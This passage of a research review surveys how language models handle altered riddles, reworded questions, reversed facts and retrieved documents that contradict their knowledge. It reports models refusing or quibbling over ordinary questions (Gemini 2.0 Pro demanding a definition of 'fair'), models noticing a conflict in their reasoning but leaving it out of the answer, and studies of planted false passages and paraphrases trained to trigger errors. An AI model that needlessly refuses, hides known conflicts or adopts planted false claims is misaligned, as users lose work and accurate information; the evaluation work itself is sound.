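The last column shows the results when Yan and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that guaranteed the problems were correct and told the model to follow their literal meaning. They did this because someone who asks when two cars driving apart will meet has probably made a mistake, and a helpful assistant might answer the question they meant to ask. The average drop shrank from 52.0 to 46.9 points, so correcting supposed typing errors explains at most a small part of it. The new prompt also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model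 began to quibble over wording. For example, it refused to say whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair".

A guarantee that a problem is correct might also suggest that it has a solution, but 32 of the edited text problems have none. Models did very badly on these. Under the ordinary prompt, o1 scored 13.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1%. Leaving these problems out would raise o1's score on the edited problems only from 29.9% to about 34%, so they do not account for the overall result.

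Some items are less sound than the rules for annotators required. In one, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river must all cross within 17 minutes, sharing a swimming ring that holds two. The classic plan sends the ring back and forth and takes exactly 17 minutes. The edited version adds that the three fastest can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross at once in 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues describe o1 as tricked because it still had the ring carried back, but the classic plan still meets the 17-minute limit. GPT-4o, which marked the answers, was instructed not to question the answer key, so it would tend to count such a reply as wrong.

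The English translation of the car problem adds an ambiguity, because two cars "traveling in opposite directions" could be heading towards each other, a possibility mentioned in GPT-4.5's response. The Chinese wording, literally "back to back", avoids this, and the main scores come from the Chinese version. Faulty items probably exaggerate the drop, but more than half of the edited problems would have to be faulty to explain the whole fall from 86% to 30%.

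o1's score rose from 29.9% to 43.9% when the prompt included five other edited problems with their solutions. It reached 49.4% when the prompt included the original version of the same problem as an example and an instruction to read literally. Lack of warning therefore explains part of the failure, but o1 often missed the change even with both versions in the prompt.

### Changed rules after reinforcement learning

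Many recent models are good at mathematics because of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct final answers. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained this way can apply a rule that contradicts ordinary mathematics. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

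Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems. For each one, it picked a rule the solution depended on, invented a contrary rule, rewrote the problem to state it, and worked out the new answer. One problem asks how many divisors 12 has. The usual method factors 12 into 2² × 3¹, adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results, giving 3 × 2 = 6. The altered problem defines the number of divisors as the sum of those results, so the answer is 3 + 2 = 5. The model being tested factored 12 correctly but still multiplied instead of adding.

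The larger model scored 74.8% on the standard problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller one fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. An answer counted as correct only if it used the new rule and no other, so the larger model followed the new rule in about two problems out of five. Chen and colleagues therefore went too far in taking the model's disregard for a new order of operations as definitive evidence that it matches patterns instead of reasoning.

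The result also cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the failures, because the researchers do not report how the same models scored on the altered problems before that training. Gemini altered only some of the standard problems, so part of the gap could be due to which ones it changed.

Three doctoral students audited 50 of the altered problems, and on average judged 93.3% unambiguous and 94.7% solvable. The audit did not cover whether Gemini's answers were right. For example, one problem redefines speed as time divided by distance, and its reference answer for a journey of 120 km in 2 hours is 1/60 km/h. The number is correct under the new rule, but the unit should be hours per kilometre. Errors in the answer key would need to be far more serious and more common than this to produce drops of 28 and 34 points.

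### Riddles without a trick

The most informative results from 2026 models come from a new set of edited riddles rather than a direct retest of the 2025 puzzles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday.

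Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. This 34-point drop is close to the average drop of 36 points for the ten models on the full set of unpuzzles a year earlier. The similarity is weak evidence about progress, because the questions differ and the nine models include older ones such as GPT-4.1.

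The pattern was reversed among 100 people who answered some of the same questions. They scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones, so the edited riddles are not inherently harder or too unclear to answer. The question "How is that possible?" encourages readers to look for a trick, but most people were not misled by it. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answer to each question, but they found that some edited riddles had valid inventive solutions and accepted those as well.

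They then tested how well each model remembered the riddles by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. If this were only because some pairs of questions were easier than others, better recall should have gone with higher scores on both versions. The lower scores on the edited versions are therefore strong evidence that the remembered solution itself interfered.

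Some recent models fail this way less often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% across both versions, while each of the other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of the edited riddles. The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning, so the scores may understate what the models can do with it. Reasoning models generally did better than the others on the unpuzzles, but not on RoR-Bench.

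Unedited riddles would no longer tell us much about this. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tested late-2026 models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, at least one model solved 72 of the 75 puzzles tagged as riddles. Such a score doesn't show whether a model recognised a riddle or worked it out.

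## Does a model state the same fact when the question is worded differently?

A model that knows a fact should state it every time, however the question is worded. Remembering the answer should be enough here, unlike with an altered riddle, where remembering the original answer makes it harder to answer correctly. In this section, factual consistency means agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of a question, not agreement with a source text.

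### Many patterns for one relation

An influential early test is ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It expresses 38 relations in 328 sentence patterns. For example, "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]" both express the relation between a television series and its first broadcaster. A program fills in X, and the model chooses Y from a list of possible answers. The consistency score is the share of pattern pairs for which the model chooses the same Y.

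Because the score counts pairs of patterns that agree, one different answer can lower it a lot. If a relation has five patterns and a model answers NBC to four of them and CBS to the fifth, only six of the ten pairs agree, for a score of 60%. BERT-large scored about 61%. It was right about 48% of the time with one standard pattern, but gave the right answer under every pattern for only about 30% of the facts.

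### Free answers to reworded questions

Unlike BERT, which fills gaps in sentences, current models answer people's questions in free text. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions and let them answer freely. Two of the four datasets test facts: SimpleQA, which has short questions about obscure details, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The other two, GSM8K and MATH-500, test mathematics.

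GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and was given a hint each time, such as to reorder the clauses or use a formal tone. A filter removed paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked exactly the same thing, and a second model checked that each version implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92.4% of cases for GSM8K, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA.

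The models answered with deterministic decoding, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, so that run-to-run noise could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. The drawback, which Miller noted for zero temperature, is that a changed answer doesn't show how much the model's preference shifted.

| Model and test | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
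|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |

Average accuracy barely changes when questions are reworded because gains cancel losses. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across the paraphrases. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had answered correctly (4.3% of the whole set) and gained 7.2% of those it had not (4.4% of the set). Its result changed on 13.9% of questions in total, so about 5% switched between a wrong answer and no answer. For weak models, nearly all the changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen3-1.7B originally answered only 1.1%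 of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its result changed on 21.8% of them.

Faulty paraphrases probably explain part of the gap between the score on the original wording and the score that requires a correct answer to every wording. The human check suggests that 3.1% of SimpleQA paraphrases change the question. If each question has eight paraphrases (about the average on GSM8K) and the faults are independent, 22% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Many of those faults would not change the answer, but a single one that does can make the question count as wrong under the stricter score.

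As a stricter check, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The share of questions on which the result changed fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 (from 3.1% to 2.0%) and by about half for GPT-4.1-mini (from 2.7% to 1.4%), but it stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5. They don't report the same check for factual questions.

Reasoning before answering helped with misconceptions much more than with obscure facts such as dates, which a model can't work out if it never learned them. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 69.8% of TruthfulQA questions right in every wording, up from 44.1%, though the 69.8% figure covers fewer questions. On SimpleQA, the share fell from 1.6% to 0.8%.

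### Typos, stray characters and synonyms

Users also make typing mistakes and paste in stray characters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared the effects of such noise with those of paraphrasing on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover logic and mathematics as well as facts. They made four groups of changes:

- **Word-level noise:** typos, extra spaces, missing minor words, and words split or run together.
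- **Padding:** quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt.
- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional appeal or a restatement of the question.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new syntax or free rewording.

The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change in each group. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
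|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 (3.2 to 15.6) | 5.4 (4.3 to 7.1) | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.5 (0.2 to 1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 (5.0 to 17.2) | 21.6 (15.1 to 28.5) | 14.8 (9.1 to 20.3) | 0.0 (0.0 to 1.1) |

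Each of these figures is for the most harmful change in its group, so a typical change does less harm. For Claude Opus 4.5, the six kinds of word-level noise lowered the score by between 0.2 and 6.5 points. The intervals come from resampling the six benchmarks, so they reflect how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark. They are rough because there are only six benchmarks.

Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by about a point or less, which fits the small changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found. The multiple-choice format may also make the task easier, since the model only has to recognise the answer. Romanou and colleagues add that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have turned awkward questions into more standard language. GPT-5 had a larger drop, but it ran with minimal reasoning. It also lost 3.7 points when the researchers put spaces around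 punctuation marks, while no other model in the main test lost more than about 1 point from that change. Its drop on paraphrases may therefore be due more to the minimal reasoning setting than to trouble with synonyms.

A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between adjacent models counts as a change, and some adjacent models had similar scores: two of the Llama models averaged 66.4% and 64.7%. Rank correlations better show how much the order changed. With six models, one swap between adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.94, and two separate swaps give 0.89. When the prompt contained no solved examples, paraphrasing changed the order slightly, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. Adding quotation marks or blank lines changed it considerably, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 respectively.

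### Paraphrases trained to cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may miss the wordings that a model handles worst. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find them. In the first stage, the model was rewarded for paraphrases that differed from one another and that DeepSeek-V3 judged to have kept the question's meaning. In the second, it received a larger reward if a paraphrase led another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to get a question wrong that it had answered correctly in the original wording. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts.

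The trained generator also produced errors in models that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of questions each model failed after first answering them correctly. PopQA contains questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

| Model | PopQA: one paraphrase | PopQA: any of five | TruthfulQA: one paraphrase | TruthfulQA: any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
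| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 65.4% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 87.0% |

The generator was instructed to use confusing phrasing, with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions, so these results do not estimate how often a user's wording would cause an error. The test also starts only from questions the model answered correctly, sometimes by luck, so it can detect correct answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become correct.

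Uncertainty about whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning matters more for GPT-5's result than for the other models'. DeepSeek-V3 judged 87.5% of single TruthfulQA paraphrases equivalent to the original, and people who checked a sample of 100 accepted 83%. That difference is within sampling error, but if a few per cent of the accepted paraphrases had changed the question, they could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2%, though not Llama's 55.1%.

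DeepSeek-V3 found paraphrases that cause errors without being specially trained to do so. Yu and colleagues gave it the same instructions as their trained generator, a far smaller model. On TruthfulQA, single paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3 caused errors in 50.8% of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. With five attempts, the rates were 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 85.8% for the trained generator.

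### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. They supported this with two different kinds of test.

The first experiment fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The training text worded each fact in many ways but always put the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 produced the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the figures were 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Strict scoring does not explain the failure, because in the reverse order GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random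 name.

The result is less surprising given that models are trained to predict each piece of text from what comes before it. Training on a sentence that begins with Hawthorne makes the composition more likely to follow the name, but does not necessarily make the name more likely to follow the composition. Models can usually reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling the fact rather than in the logic.

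The second test involved no new training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. They then asked it to name the child of each parent in those pairs, and it was right 33% of the time. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

The celebrity test can be criticized because its two questions are not equally hard. Many web pages about Cruise mention his mother, but very few start with her. A parent who is not famous may also share a name with many other people, and GPT-4's training may have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Llama models without such training, which addresses the objection about privacy but not the one about how few pages start with the parent.

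The fine-tuning experiment does control for frequency, since the invented facts could have appeared in GPT-3's training data only in the order the researchers chose. But it is artificial, because a short round of extra training on a small set of facts differs from ordinary training, where a well-known fact appears in many documents and often in both orders. The experiment is good evidence that order alone can produce the failure. The celebrity test shows a similar gap in real knowledge, but it is unknown how much of the 46 points comes from order. Both sets of figures come from models from 2023 or earlier, and later training methods have targeted the problem.

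### Not known, or not retrieved?

GPT-4 had evidently learned the link between Cruise and Pfeiffer but could not retrieve it from her name. Faghih and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about paraphrases. They argue that a model that answers correctly in at least one wording must have the knowledge, because a free-form answer has thousands of possible values, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

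Crediting a model with a fact because it answers at least one wording correctly is too generous for many questions. Suppose a model has learned only the decade in which a singer released a record, and gives a random year from that decade for each of eight wordings. It has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being right at least once. TruthfulQA questions often amount to a choice between a popular myth and its denial, so one correct answer is even weaker evidence.

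The wrong answers would help show whether the model has learned the fact or is guessing. If five of the eight wordings produce the same correct year and the other three produce three different wrong ones, the model has probably learned the fact, whereas if all eight produce different years, one of them correct, it seems to be guessing. For factual questions, however, Faghih and colleagues report only whether each answer was right, wrong or missing. If a rewording changes a right answer to "I don't know", the model may still favour the right answer and only have become more likely to abstain.

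They also tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it. GPT-4.1 improved from 39.4% to 41.8% correct while its wrong answers stayed at about 50%, which is consistent with better retrieval, though the gain is small. GPT-3.5 improved from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4o did slightly worse with paraphrasing.

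Further training gives better evidence of a retrieval problem. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on paraphrased SimpleQuestions items with their correct answers, then tested it on PopQA questions paraphrased by DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 10.6%, and its average accuracy rose from 15.9% to 17.9%. Unless the two datasets share facts, the training cannot have taught the model the PopQA answers, so it probably became better at retrieving some answers it had already stored. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 26.5% to 24.5%, possibly because a model that varies its answers less makes fewer lucky guesses.

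A model that answers inconsistently may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but fail to retrieve it for some wordings. The difference matters more to someone trying to fix the model than to someone relying on its answers, because a missing fact has to be added, while poor retrieval might improve with a better prompt or training on more wordings.

### Steady answers and true ones

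If a model gives contradictory replies to a question with only one correct answer, at least one reply must be wrong, but matching replies don't show that the model is right. A model that has learned the popular but false claim that goldfish remember things for only a few seconds might answer "a few seconds" to ten versions of the question. Those ten replies are no better evidence than one, because they all rest on the same mistake. On ParaRel, a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject, is 100% consistent but about 23% accurate.

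Stability can still be a useful clue. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence before an unchanged question. For example, they put a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of a career before the question of which EP Rosalía released in 2019. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. They call the resulting score cross-contextual consistency, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

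They then compared how well the score and two older methods separated right answers from wrong ones. The older methods were agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt and agreement across paraphrases. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test (average of 16 models) | Neutral sentence added | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases |
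|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| SimpleQA | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

The new score did best on all four, but on SimpleQA it beat repeating the prompt by only 0.03. Its advantage looks much larger when the scores are read as probabilities of being right, with an average error on SimpleQA of 0.166, against 0.393 for repetition. But models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so any method that gives lower scores overall will look better on that measure, even if it is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

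An AUROC of 0.823 also means that the wrong answer was steadier than the right one in nearly one comparison in five, and in two in five on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models tended to be wrong and hardly changed their answers when the context changed. They suggest that the models share misconceptions picked up in training. For such questions, a tester needs a source other than the model for the correct answer.

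## Does a model follow a document that contradicts what it learned?

Many AI products search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a model answer questions about things it never learned, but a retrieved document may contradict the model's existing knowledge, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Here, factual consistency means agreement with a source text.

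### Swapping the answer in a passage

To create a conflict, a tester finds a question that the model answers correctly with no passage in the prompt. The tester then replaces the answer with a false one throughout a passage that supports it, and asks again with the altered passage in the prompt. The reply may match the passage, the model's parametric knowledge, or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the replacement, calling their technique entity substitution. Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question is whom the country fought in the First World War. They chose questions slightly differently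 from the basic procedure, keeping those that a model answered correctly with the original passage. They had trained the model on many of these questions, so they knew what it had learned.

They summarised the replies with a memorisation ratio, which is the number of replies giving the original answer divided by the number giving either the original or the substitute. If 30 of 100 replies say Germany, 50 say Taiwan and 20 say something else, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio ignores replies that match neither answer, which were common. A version of Google's T5 model trained on search questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It repeated the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%.

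Models relied more on memory when their training passages often lacked the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions the model had been trained on. Larger models also relied more on memory. For questions whose answers appeared in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

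Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. In one altered passage, the United States had "1000 sq metres farmers". Later researchers had language models write whole passages supporting the false answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts the 2021 models, which kept the learned answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which models followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, because after a swap the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different generations of models.

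### Slight errors and absurd ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the document was. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

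The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last covers cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Followed the false document | Did neither | Followed the correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
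| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus followed false documents much less often than GPT-4o but used correct ones equally well, so it was not simply less likely to use documents in general.

Models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer. They also followed it less often when they were more confident, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability a model assigned to its answer without the document. This second effect varied by topic. Where it was strongest, a 10-point rise in that probability was associated with a 4.5-point drop in how often models followed the document.

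They used this pattern to choose between a model's two answers, taking whichever had the higher probability relative to other answers of its kind. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made the model about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the document was correct.

The answer key contains at least one serious error. A published example gives the Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. Such errors could make the comparison between true and false documents less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Claude Opus and GPT-4o.

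### Missing, conflicting and counterfactual evidence

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models stick to the documents they receive. Every prompt tells the model to use only the information provided. The roughly 4,900 items fall into three tasks.

In the first, a language model rewrote a passage to remove the answer, and the correct reply was "unknown". One passage gives figures for commuters in Dallas in 2015, but the question is about 2009. All 18 models did worse on these passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%.

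The second task joined an original passage to an altered one that supported a different answer, and the correct reply was "conflict". OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89.35%, while the Phi-3 models averaged 5.8%. The instruction to look for conflicts also lowered accuracy on ordinary passages that contained none, which a test with only conflicting passages would not have shown. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction to these ordinary passages, accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

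The third task used multiple-choice school science questions. For each one, a language model wrote a long passage with invented evidence for a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic, and that answer was scored as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough to follow.

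### Which answer is right?

GPT-4o followed false documents 60.8% of the time on ClashEval and 47.5% of the time on FaithEval. ClashEval scores this as failure and FaithEval as success. The difference in scoring is partly justified by the instructions. FaithEval told models to use only the passage, while ClashEval's standard prompt told them to use the retrieved text to answer the question. A model that obeyed the ClashEval prompt literally would therefore have lost marks when the text was false.

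Whether a model should follow a document that contradicts what it learned depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a report wants to know its claims, including the mistaken ones. Someone who asks how much of a drug to take wants the safe dose, and a good adviser would notice a misprint that multiplied it by ten. A model can get full marks by copying everything if a test rewards only agreement with the passage, or by ignoring the passage if the test rewards only resistance to false ones.

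ClashEval avoids this by averaging accuracy over the two kinds of case in its table. A model that always followed the document or always ignored it would score 50%. Claude Opus scored 74.3%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Llama 3 50.0%.

Often the best reply gives both the document's answer and the one the model learned. Given the passage in which Australia's parliament moves the capital to Adelaide, a model could reply that the capital is Adelaide according to the passage but Canberra according to its training data. This would help readers who want a summary of the passage and readers who want the facts. Tests that accept only a single short answer cannot give credit for such a reply.

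### Telling the model which source to trust

Clear instructions can remove much of the ambiguity about whether a model should follow a document. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions without saying how to treat it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. This is not necessarily gullibility, because a person who states something and then asks about it may want an answer that takes the statement as given. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the models answered the question first and then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted their answer.

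In a further test, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to rely only on the document or to use their own knowledge. They agreed with the false sentence close to 100% of the time under the first instruction and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, under the second. Agreeing 71% of the time after being told to use its own knowledge is a failure, whichever source a model should follow by default. However, the model may not have known some of the facts in question, in which case it had no answer of its own to give.

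In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) compared instructions more closely. They took 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs and had Gemini 3 Flash write a true passage and a false one for each. In the "baseline" prompt, they told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. In the "verify" prompt, they told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, treat it as the primary basis for the answer, and abstain if it was unreliable.

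| Model | Adopted the false answer: baseline | Verify | Correct with a true passage: baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

Asking the model for a check made both results worse. One question was which caucus Representatives Greene and Gosar had tried to form in April 2021. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. With the verify prompt, it abstained when the passage was true and gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when the passage was false.

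The verify prompt told models both to check the passage and to give it priority, and the priority instruction seems to cause the harm. On 902 questions about later events, a prompt that only gave the passage priority raised adoption of false answers in all five models tested, from 82.3% to 97.3% for o4-mini. Adding the instruction to check lowered o4-mini's rate only to 95.6%, although it lowered Llama 4 Maverick's much more. The verify prompt also told models to abstain if they distrusted the passage, which left them little room to give a correct answer from memory. That could explain why they gave fewer correct answers, but not why they so often adopted false ones.

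A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers that it had replaced with planted ones under the verify prompt. Its accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline.

Even under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer to at least about a quarter of the 1,422 questions it had answered correctly without a passage. This minimum assumes that it adopted the false answer to every other question. Lai and Huang used Gemini 3 Flash to write the passages and judge the replies, without human review, so small differences between models are uncertain. A GPT-5.1 judge agreed with Gemini on 92.0% of a sample of 200 replies, and the largest effects in the table are far too big to be explained by that level of disagreement.

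### Does the model mention the conflict?

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) examined whether models tell the user when a document contradicts what they learned, in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. Without a document, every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model then wrote a convincing document supporting one of the wrong answers.

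In a multiple-choice test with these documents, the models chose the document's answer more often than the one they had learned. Across this test and two older sets of conflicts, the models pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their replies. They adopted false answers most often in psychology, where they also mentioned the conflict least often. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the explanation to the user. Many products hide that reasoning, so their users would not see the warning.

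Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in ordinary requests. One request asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds to the chest. The patient in the original exam question has blood pressing on his heart and needs pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around it. The document instead recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. The user doesn't ask whether the document is right, so a model has to raise the problem on its own.

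Claude Sonnet 5 refused such requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the claim more often than the others. Only these two complied less with high-stakes requests, such as the hospital protocol, than with requests to expand personal notes. Models flagged nearly all of the most implausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible, which users are also least likely to question. The same models rated the documents' plausibility, so this result partly shows that models miss errors they find believable. They also sometimes flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, so a high rate of warnings may partly reflect false alarms.

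Results for agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, are uneven. On *KC-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.65 out of 1 on retail tasks but only 0.18 in the Region domain. Adding newer models to the comparison raised the best Region score from 0.51 to 0.68.

### Testing the checkers

Developers often use an automatic checker to test whether a summary agrees with its source. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) counts a summary as inconsistent if it contains a statement that a reader could not infer from the document, even if the statement is true. A checker should therefore reject a correct fact that the summariser added from its own knowledge.

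Training a checker takes many examples of good and bad summary sentences, which are expensive to collect. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues generated them automatically to train a checker called FactCC (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, 2019). Their program took sentences from news articles, paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back, and labelled both versions consistent. It then corrupted these sentences in four ways and labelled the results inconsistent.

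| Corruption | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Swap a number | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Add or remove a negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Swap a pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The replacement names and numbers came from the same article, so a checker could not find the errors just by looking for words missing from the source. The program also repeated or deleted a few words at random to prepare the checker for clumsy summaries. The researchers trained BERT on the resulting examples, which numbered about a million and were roughly half inconsistent.

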